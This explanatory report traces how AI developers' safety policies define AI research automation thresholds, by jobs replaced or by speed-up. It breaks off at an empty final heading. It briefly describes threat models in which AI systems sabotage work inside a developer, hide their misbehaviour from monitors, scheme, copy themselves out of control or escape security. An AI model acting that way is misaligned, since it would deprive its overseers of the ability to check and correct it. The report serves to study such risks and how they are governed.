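# Defining AI research automation thresholds by jobs replaced or by speed-up

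## What an AI research automation threshold is

An AI research automation threshold is a point, set in advance in a developer's safety policy, at which AI does so much AI research that the policy requires stronger precautions. The leading developers Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) have each written one. Some of these thresholds describe a human job that an AI system could take over, while others specify how many times faster AI progress has become.

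The wording of a threshold now has practical consequences. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met its own threshold. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Five days before the amendment, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, had published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

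### Safety frameworks and how a threshold works in them

A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer links what its models can do to the precautions it will take. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR with first proposing such policies. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

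Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then define a threshold as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to do so. They run "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to the threshold, and they set an alert level below it so that a model doesn't cross the threshold unnoticed between rounds of testing. A model that reaches the alert level gets a closer review and a response plan. The precautions are mostly security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and controls on how people and programs use the model.

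What a developer must do when a model crosses a threshold depends on the level and the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. Senior staff make a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic declines to commit to the latter on its own. Crossing a threshold therefore requires a developer to halt in some cases, and in others mainly to make its case publicly.

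Cybersecurity offers a recent example of the whole sequence. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In September 2026, after further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach this level and therefore required stronger safeguards. OpenAI was also revising the framework at the time, as Constantin (2026) had reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

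Research automation differs from hacking because the developer is itself the most determined user of its models for AI research. With hacking, a developer worries that some outsider will get more out of a model than its own testers did, but Google expects no other group to put much more effort than it does into using a model for AI research. Google therefore lets its assessors use the company's own record of speeding up its research as evidence, alongside tests of the model. For the same reason, precautions must also cover use inside the company, where a model may be doing research long before any customer sees it.

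### What AI progress is made from

Whether automated research would speed up AI progress depends on the inputs to that progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three: computation ("compute"), better algorithms, and data. Training compute, the amount of computation used to produce a model, has grown about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. Algorithmic progress means better methods that achieve the same capability with less compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, which is a common estimate, a model that took 10,000 top-end chips to train in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

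People have to think of better methods and then try them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Running experiments takes chips, often a great many. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and to training that never directly produced a public model.

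AI can replace or supplement the researchers' labour in this process, but it cannot replace the chips as easily. How far that limits AI's effect is probably the largest disagreement in the subject. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as depending on experiment compute alone, so in that model an unlimited supply of artificial researchers would add nothing. Most other models let labour and compute substitute for each other to some degree. The data do not show how much, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the one attempt they cite to estimate it from relative prices as inconclusive. If labour is a poor substitute for compute, a company could hand all of its research to AI and see only a modest speed-up.

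### Effective compute

More compute and better methods both raise capability, so analysts often combine them into one figure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a developer trains a new model on three times as much compute as the last one, using methods that get three times as much out of each unit. The new model has nine times the effective compute, and it should perform about as well as a model trained with the old methods on nine times the compute. Anthropic uses these figures in its policy to illustrate a period of ordinary progress. The growth of effective compute over time is called effective scaling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts this growth at more than tenfold a year, counting only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

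A developer can count its own chips, but it has to infer the algorithmic part of the measure by estimating how much compute an older method would have needed for the same result. Published estimates vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list figures from threefold a year for pretraining to tenfold for the whole process of building a model, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range that goes up to sixtyfold.

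*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traced most of the measured algorithmic gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the move to the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Together these made up 88% of the improvement in its extrapolation, and both help more as models get bigger. Some of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore come from using larger computers. This is a problem for a threshold based on effective compute, because effective compute can jump without people or machines doing better research.

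### Recursive self-improvement

These thresholds mark points on the way to recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, defines this as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor. Anthropic thought this had not happened and was not inevitable. AI wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, though Anthropic thinks that figure is somewhat high. Its models could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but they were much weaker at choosing which experiments were worth doing.

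Other writers use the term more loosely, sometimes for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include most of the history of toolmaking. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to split it into separate concepts. They call AI research automatable when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at equal cost. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up even if nobody adds staff or chips.

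Their condition for it is fairly simple to state. Take a 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency and ask what it does to the pace of further improvement. There is a direct effect, which in most industries is well below 1%, because the easy ideas go first. And there is an effect by way of the models, since better methods make more capable AI, which then does more of the research. If the two effects add up to more than 1%, growth speeds up by itself. If they add up to less, it fades:

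(direct effect) + (effect of AI capability on research × effect of better methods on AI capability) > 1

The economists used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. They found that each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimated that the actual figure since coding agents appeared was 9% and rising. That estimate relies largely on engineers' reported gains, so the gap between 9% and 15% is unreliable. It is more certain that AI could do all of a company's research without setting off a self-sustaining acceleration, if ideas get harder to find quickly enough, and that the pace of progress could also double without setting one off.

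### Why automated AI research is a danger

These frameworks cover automated AI research alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks, even though it harms nobody directly, partly because it could make other dangers arrive sooner. Anthropic argues that automated AI research alone could speed up capabilities so much that every other threat in its policy develops very quickly. Google argues that someone who stole a model able to automate AI research, and had enough computing power, could use it to reach far more dangerous capabilities in a short time.

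The other part concerns oversight. OpenAI worries that new capabilities and risks could appear faster than its current oversight practices can identify and address them. Chan and colleagues make this more precise with the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap by increasing the need for oversight. AI systems doing research produce more code and decisions to review each day, and each decision carries higher stakes when each new model is a bigger jump. Automation can also reduce the oversight available, since there may be fewer human reviewers, and those who remain lose the close knowledge of the systems that lets them spot mistakes. Safety research could speed up too, but perhaps by less, because AI improves fastest at work that is easy to score, and safety is harder to measure than capability,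 particularly if a model hides its misbehaviour.

None of this is certain, and Chan and colleagues also make the opposite case. AI systems leave logs of their work that human researchers do not, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not tolerate. Staff whom AI relieves of routine coding could spend the time on oversight, though they could also spend it on building the next model. Faster progress would also bring the benefits of AI sooner, but it would not speed up legislatures or retraining schemes. The argument for setting a threshold beforehand is that a developer that waits to see which effect is larger may find out too late to do much about it.

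### Jobs and speed-ups

A job anchor is a threshold defined by human work that an AI could take over. Google's framework has a clear example, which a model would meet if it could take over all the work of any Google research team working to make AI more capable, at roughly the same cost. An acceleration multiplier is a threshold defined by how many times faster AI progress is than a stated baseline, either a past period or a hypothetical case without AI's help. Anthropic's policy sets one at double the pace of progress without significant AI contributions.

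AI can affect research by doing the work in place of people, which is substitution, or by making researchers more productive while they stay in the work, which is uplift. Job anchors mostly measure substitution. A multiplier counts either one, as long as progress is faster and AI is plausibly the reason.

A job anchor measures what a model can do, and the natural test is to give the model the tasks that make up the job and compare it with people who hold that job. Chan and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and leave out much of the other work, such as deciding which ideas to pursue. A job anchor can also miss a speed-up that happens while people are still employed. In May, METR (2026) objected that the argument in Anthropic's February risk report did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

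An acceleration multiplier measures the resulting speed-up, which is closer to what people fear. Testing it takes a score for progress, an agreed baseline, and a way to separate AI's contribution from that of extra staff and chips. It also tends to be a lagging indicator, showing acceleration only after the research behind it has been done. OpenAI's framework uses a multiplier of five, sustained for several months. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI never defines the unit of progress, and estimates that the equivalent of about three years of progress would pass before the threshold was met. A multiplier can also miss a company where AI has taken over nearly all of the research but a shortage of chips keeps the pace about the same.

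## How Anthropic wrote and rewrote its threshold

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, and six of them set or changed the wording that bears on AI research. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, appears to be the latest. Across these versions, the threshold has mostly become harder to reach, and the consequences of reaching it have become lighter.

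| Version | Job an AI would take over | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | None; the trigger was early signs of autonomous replication | None |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | An entry-level, remote-only researcher | Two average years of 2018–2024 growth in effective compute within one year |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | The same job, now a separate threshold (AI R&D-4) | The same speed-up, now a separate and higher threshold (AI R&D-5) |
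| 3.0 (February 2026) | None | A model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | All research scientists and research engineers, within a factor of 5 in cost | Double the pace expected without significant AI contributions |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Same as 3.1 | Double that pace, and also double the fastest sustained pace seen without such contributions |

### Replication as the first trigger

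The first version had no threshold for AI research. Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. The test for replication was a set of tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours, such as writing a simple worm that spreads between undefended machines. A model that passed half of them would count as ASL-3.

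Anthropic mentioned AI research only in some early guesses about ASL-4. One possible sign of that level was that a model's weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program", so the worry was more about theft than about Anthropic's own use of the model. The company added that a system able to automate all scientific research might belong at a higher level.

Anthropic promised to pause training if a model came close to the next level before the right security was ready. It also promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and to do the same for each later level. It compared writing rules for systems nobody had yet built to "building the airplane while flying it", and expected to revise the rules.

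### One threshold with two halves

In version 2.0, in October 2024, Anthropic concluded that the replication abilities did not call for ASL-3 precautions. It had picked them partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It demoted them to a "checkpoint", which a model would reach if it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would then test the model further and speed up its own preparations.

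A model could cross the new AI research threshold by fully automating the work of "an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", as measured by its performance on representative tasks, or by causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic feared that such abilities could bring advances faster than it could evaluate them, and thought they might also be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields. The company treated the checkpoint as a stage before the threshold, so a model that fell short of the checkpoint could not have crossed the threshold.

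Anthropic counted the acceleration as dramatic if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. In a footnote, Anthropic calculated average growth of about 35-fold a year by multiplying 4.2 for training compute, 2.8 for algorithmic efficiency and 3 for improvements made after pretraining. Two years of such growth in one meant an increase of roughly a thousandfold. The factor of 3 was an informal estimate, so the threshold was less precise than it looked. The definition also covered faster growth from any cause, so on a literal reading a developer could have met it by buying enough chips.

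Version 2.0 required Anthropic to make a case that a model was well short of each threshold if it wanted to keep its existing precautions. If it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold. Version 2.0 also dropped tests fixed in advance. Anthropic argued that such tests can miss new risks, and that the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Some critics had seen the original policy's aim as tying particular test results to particular precautions, and thought the change weakened that link. The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that, beyond a passing mention of replication, the policy didn't address models that copy themselves out of the company's control or scheme against it.

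### Two thresholds with different precautions

In version 2.1, which took effect in March 2025, Anthropic split the two halves into separate thresholds. AI R&D-4 was the automation of the entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5 was the dramatic acceleration, defined as before. Anthropic also dropped the phrase about representative tasks, so nothing in the policy indicated how anyone would judge whether a model could do the job.

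The split mattered mainly because of the precautions attached to each threshold. Under version 2.0, crossing the threshold in either way had required ASL-3 security, which protects a model's weights against most thieves other than states. Anthropic had also expected to need protection against states, especially for acceleration. Version 2.1 required protection against states only for AI R&D-5. For AI R&D-4, it required ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case", a written argument in which the company identified the main risks from models pursuing goals of their own and explained how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. A model that could replace junior researchers would therefore get weaker security than Anthropic had expected less than six months earlier, though the written case was now a firm requirement.

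Critics complained that Anthropic had moved the old trigger up a level. In October 2024, automating the work of an entry-level researcher had been the next threshold, and reaching it would have triggered ASL-3. That threshold was now called AI R&D-4, and people at the company referred to it as an ASL-4 threshold, although it still required ASL-3 security. An Anthropic employee agreed that the terminology was confusing but replied that the company had dropped nothing. The employee said that the thresholds were clearly specified and that no model had reached them. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the employee said, Anthropic had tested it against AI R&D-4 and ruled out that it had reached the threshold.

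The reply answers the charge that Anthropic had abandoned the threshold, but not a narrower objection. Anthropic had ASL-3 security in place by the time it released Claude Opus 4, so crossing AI R&D-4 after that would have required only the affirmative case and no new security. One critic would have preferred the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint as the threshold, so that Anthropic could practice applying its policy before it had an unlimited supply of automated researchers.

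In the notes to version 2.2, a small update in May 2025, Anthropic explained why it asked for a written case and not for stronger security. It said the danger at AI R&D-4 generally did not depend on anyone stealing the model, but came from AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company. That is a fair description of one danger, but critics pointed out that an AI able to do a junior researcher's work could also speed up a hostile or careless developer that got hold of it, a worry Anthropic had itself written down in 2023.

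In version 2.1, Anthropic also dropped its promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below. It argued that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and promised instead to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. When Claude Opus 4 came out, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises. Anthropic had defined the next thresholds by then, but had not described the full ASL-4 safeguards. It had disclosed the change in the notes at the end of the policy, but on its public page of updates, Anthropic (2026) mentioned only the new promise.

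### The entry-level researcher disappears

By the start of 2026 the job anchor had become hard to apply. On February 10 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but added that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult". This required more subjective judgments than the company would have liked. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the Opus 4.6 report on February 10 as well.

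Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 broadened the concern to AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For the time being, Anthropic would assess only AI research, where AI systems are probably strongest and measurement is easier. The "working operationalization", the test the company would apply, was whether a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one year.

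In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that this was the old definition of AI R&D-5, the higher of the two earlier thresholds, which had now become the only one. Anthropic had also made the definition vaguer by leaving out effective compute, the 35-fold rate and the thousandfold figure. The burden of proof had moved too, because Anthropic no longer had to show that a model was below the threshold. The threshold would now apply once Anthropic determined that a model had reached it, so a case that was too close to call no longer counted as a crossing.

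The main thing AI R&D-4 still required was a written argument about misaligned models, and Anthropic was already publishing something close to one. The timing invites the suspicion that Anthropic removed the threshold because it was about to cross it, but the removal changed less in practice than that suggests. Version 3.0 turned the published arguments into regular risk reports, due every three to six months. Williams and Freund caution that these reports may include only some of the analysis that an affirmative case would have contained, and that Anthropic no longer commits to producing such a case. Version 3.0 also left no official marker between ordinary progress and a doubling of its pace. Anthropic conceded that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding precautions, might be sensible, but it did not add any.

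### The current wording, clause by clause

Readers soon found the new sentence ambiguous. It could mean that AI doubled the pace of progress in capabilities, or only that AI doubled researchers' productivity, which is a much lower bar. In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic settled on the pace of progress. On its updates page, the company called this a minor update that did not significantly change the substance, but in the policy's own notes it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold. The second description is more accurate, because version 3.1 brought back a job anchor at a far higher level than the one Anthropic had just removed, and replaced a baseline of specific past years with a hypothetical one in which AI had not contributed much to research.

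Version 3.4 keeps that structure. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if it determines that either of two things is true.

The first condition is that its models "would be able to fully substitute" for its entire set of research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost. Competitive means within a factor of 5, so the AI could cost several times as much as the staff and still count. Because the wording is "would be able to", the condition could hold without Anthropic dismissing anyone. The bar is much higher than it was in 2024. A model that could do the whole job of a new recruit but couldn't choose a research direction for the company would not cross the threshold under the current wording.

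The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, for reasons probably related to the automation of AI research. It has several conditions, and Anthropic asks for a different degree of confidence in each.

The threshold requires the pace of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" to double. Anthropic explains in a footnote that this means making two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve it. The wording doesn't specify whose capabilities count, whereas the 2024 definition referred to the world's most capable model. Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast is enough, as it was in 2024, when the wording was "observed or projected".

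The next condition is the baseline, the part of the policy that Anthropic changed most between April and July. Version 3.1 compared progress only with the pace the company would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to research. Version 3.4 also compares it with the fastest pace the company has observed without such contributions, over at least three generations of models, and requires progress to be double both paces.

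The addition settles a case that had come up in discussion. Suppose progress has been steady for years but would now fall to half its old pace without AI, because good ideas are getting scarcer or chips are running short. AI tools make up the difference, so the pace stays the same. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, which meets version 3.1's requirement of a doubling. It does not count under version 3.4, because progress is no faster than before.

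Anthropic's reason is that a constant or slowing rate of progress gives no particular grounds for expecting a take-off. If other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, progress will most likely continue as before. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

This is reasonable if runaway progress is the only concern. But the oversight problem described in the previous section doesn't depend on an unusual pace. In the example, AI accounts for half of a developer's progress, and people have to check its work whether or not the total has risen. The slowdown may also end. If it came from a chip shortage and a large new supply arrived, the pace could jump quickly, and the threshold would have given the developer no warning.

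It must also be "plausible" that the doubling is substantially due to the automation of research or engineering, rather than to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. Anthropic thus closed a gap in the 2024 definition, under which buying chips could have been enough. It also set a low standard of proof, since automation only has to be a plausible cause of the doubling, not a proven one.

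Last, if the trend continues, it must seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration", whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could" do so. Almost any doubling could lead to further acceleration, but people can reasonably dispute whether it probably will. Both of the July changes made the threshold harder to meet. The company must also now judge more things for itself: what progress would have been without AI, what caused the speed-up, and where the trend is heading. The policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying it out, responsible for judgment calls on interpretation.

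### What crossing the threshold has triggered

Until 2026, crossing the threshold meant that Anthropic had to have certain safeguards in place or stop. Under Anthropic (2024), if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the company could first use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights, depending on which kind of protection was missing. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security was adequate.

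In a footnote, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk level and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the company's commitments were therefore conditional in principle, although many people had taken the promise to pause as binding.

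Anthropic argued explicitly in version 3.0 that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. For this reason, it separated its own plans from its industry-wide recommendations, which it won't commit to alone. Williams and Freund report a second motive. The old policy gave the company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would have brought very burdensome precautions or even a pause.

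Anthropic now lists the strictest precautions for automated research as recommendations. It thinks a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument on three points. First, using or stealing the model should not make anyone significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, including teams backed by leading states. Second, malicious insiders, possibly including the company's chief executive, should not be able to use or steal the model to cause one. Third, the models should be unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own initiative. The first point would probably require security at about Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, a level meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights.

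Anthropic's own plans for the threshold include ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for problems. Most of these come from a public list of goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes the goals as targets it will grade itself against, not as hard commitments, and is pursuing them regardless of the threshold. Anthropic says it had already launched the security projects by April 2026.

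Two sets of provisions do depend on whether a model crosses the automated research threshold, because Anthropic calls a model that crosses it "highly capable". One set covers external review. When a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version is "significantly redacted", at least one external reviewer must receive a nearly complete copy, and Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish a commentary within 30 days. A report is significantly redacted if the omissions would prevent a reader from meaningfully assessing whether the conclusions are right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy) can each decide that a report meets this definition. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company.

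Crossing the threshold does not by itself require a review if Anthropic publishes enough for outsiders to judge, because the review requirement makes up for what the public can't read. The requirement is less important than it was in February, because version 3.2, in April, allowed the Trust to request an external review of any risk report. Anthropic's risk reports must also cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, whether or not the model has crossed the threshold.

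The other provisions depend on competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no rival will have one soon. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or loses its lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that kind of argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed those rivals' precautions, and delay until it does. It warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

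A third case falls between these two: a rival is close behind and can't show that its models are safe. Crossing the threshold then doesn't commit Anthropic to any delay. The company gave this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the loss of the promise to pause, which they think makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They later took a more favourable view, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and partly because they value the risk reports. They still object that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

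The link between the threshold and these provisions also has a drafting problem. "Highly capable" describes a model. That fits the first way of crossing the threshold well enough, since it concerns what Anthropic's models can do, but the second way concerns the pace of progress. If progress doubles, several models may have contributed, and some may already be out of use. Anthropic has no rule for deciding which of them counts as highly capable, so it would have to use its judgment here too.

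## How OpenAI wrote and rewrote its threshold

OpenAI has reworded its threshold only once. It published a beta of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025, which still appears to be in force. The beta included automated AI research in a broad category about autonomous models. Version 2 gave it its own category. The High level in that category uses a job title to describe uplift, and the Critical level pairs a job-based criterion with a speed-up multiplier.

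### Research as a part of autonomy

In the beta, OpenAI (2023) rated models from low to critical on cybersecurity, persuasion, "model autonomy", and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It placed AI research under autonomy because it considered autonomy a prerequisite for self-improvement, as well as for a model stealing its own weights or acquiring resources.

A model would reach High if it could carry out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks in a working codebase and those tasks were a significant step towards self-improvement. OpenAI's example was a code change that trains a new model on very varied data to make it better at editing code. OpenAI expected such a model to speed up AI research immediately, but thought the gains might stay limited because the model would not have shown that it could sustain the improvements and would still need access to computing power.

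A model could reach Critical by fully automating research, by replicating profitably in the wild with minimal instructions, or by escaping whatever security was in place. For research, OpenAI gave the example of a model that finds and validates a twofold gain in compute efficiency on its own. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a twofold gain is seven or eight months of ordinary progress. A company could check this fairly directly by leaving the model to work and measuring the result. But OpenAI set no limit on time or cost, so a single lucky discovery might have counted.

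OpenAI scored each model before and after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if its score with safeguards was Medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that score was High or lower. It planned to repeat its tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Neither the High nor the Critical level referred to a job or a rate of progress.

### The wording of version 2

In version 2, OpenAI separated self-improvement from the rest of autonomy. It moved replication and long-range autonomy to a list of subjects for further research because its accounts of how they could cause harm were not yet mature enough. It kept tracking self-improvement because of the risk of a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities". Tracked risks also had to be measurable, and critics later disputed whether self-improvement met that requirement.

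A model now reaches High if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to what those researchers could do in 2024. The engineer is a unit for measuring how much help the researchers get, although the wording resembles a job anchor. The researchers stay in their jobs, and the model doesn't have to be able to do the engineer's job. It could reach High by saving every researcher a few hours a day on many small tasks, provided the total benefit was as large.

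One strength of comparing AI to a human assistant is that a chip shortage would hold back both, since both have to wait for chips to run experiments. The High threshold therefore measures how much help researchers receive, whether or not that help speeds up AI progress. Its fixed 2024 baseline also keeps the standard from rising as researchers get used to better tools.

OpenAI describes its Critical threshold as recursive self-improvement, "i.e., fully automated AI R&D", and defines it by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that the model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to its successor o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months".

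The rewrite made the test based on jobs replaced harder to meet. Under the beta, a model that could do all of OpenAI's research unaided would have been Critical, even if it was no better than the current staff. Under version 2, the same model would not be "superhuman", so it would count only if progress also ran five times as fast. The definition that follows the phrase "fully automated AI R&D" is stricter than the phrase suggests.

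The multiplier depends on how long a generation took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time, which implies that a generation originally took about 20 weeks. This is consistent with the 19 weeks between its release of the full version of o1 in December 2024 and of o3 in April 2025. But OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 and announced o3 that December, only 14 weeks later, which would make the shortened time less than three weeks.

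### The precautions at each level

At High, the only precaution OpenAI lists specifically for self-improvement is security controls that meet its High standard. A model at High for cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale use inside the company. The lack of a similar internal-use requirement for self-improvement is odd, since the research happens inside the company. Under long-range autonomy, OpenAI does say that it may require a report on safeguards against misalignment for a model at High in any category.

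OpenAI's explanation is that self-improvement may only be starting to accelerate at High. By then, it wants to have made significant progress on the large investments in safety research, operations and security that Critical would require. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, promised stronger requirements for minimising risk, but the requirements for self-improvement at High became lighter. The beta barred the release of any model that still scored High after safeguards, whereas version 2 allows release once security is adequate. The two versions define High differently, so this comparison is rough.

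At the Critical threshold, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. The forum analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not specified them as of April 2025. The literal wording would let OpenAI end the halt just by specifying them, but Critical also requires safeguards during development, so OpenAI would presumably have to put them in place as well.

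A cybersecurity case has since tested what "halt" means. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached Critical. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it was still promising that update, and it released Astra in September under version 2's definition.

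The restrictions on Astra did little to reduce total training. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Such restrictions may be acceptable for hacking, where the danger comes from one especially capable model. They would be a weaker response to runaway research, because the other models could continue it. OpenAI concluded that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to the computing power that new controls free up.

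### How OpenAI has classified its models

In April 2025, o3 and o4-mini became the first models OpenAI assessed under version 2. OpenAI found both below High in all three categories it tracked. Over the next year and a half, none of the models it released, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, reached High for self-improvement.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that would suggest a model has reached the level. Its Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, then weighs the results along with other evidence. For GPT-6 Astra, the most informative published result came from a test on 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 78%, clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's but below the preset score for High.

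Other tests covered writing fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware, speeding up the training of a small language model, improving an existing model with further training, and machine-learning competitions. OpenAI cautioned that success with a small model does not show that Astra could design and carry out a frontier training run.

These tests measure what a model can do by itself, whereas High is about how much it helps OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, which in hours is about three full-time assistants per researcher. Usage figures alone can't settle whether a model has reached High, because the framework gives no way to convert hours of agent work into hours of an engineer's work. Many of the agents needed a person to steer them, and OpenAI had only just declared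 that it had an "automated research intern", which is well short of a mid-career engineer.

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that it had rated High for self-improvement. OpenAI announced the rating on November 17 in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and found that GPT-6.2 Sol, assessed at the same time, was still below High. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) credited OpenAI with admitting that Astra had reached High, but doubted that the extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when it mattered most.

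Reaching High for self-improvement added no new security requirement, because OpenAI had already rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology, and each of those ratings required at least High-level security. Anthropic's AI R&D-4 would likewise have added none once ASL-3 security was in place. OpenAI's rating did lead to some new analysis. The GPT-6.2 card has a section on how self-improvement could cause harm, while the card for GPT-6 Astra had such sections only for biological and chemical risks and for cybersecurity.

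### Is a factor of five too high?

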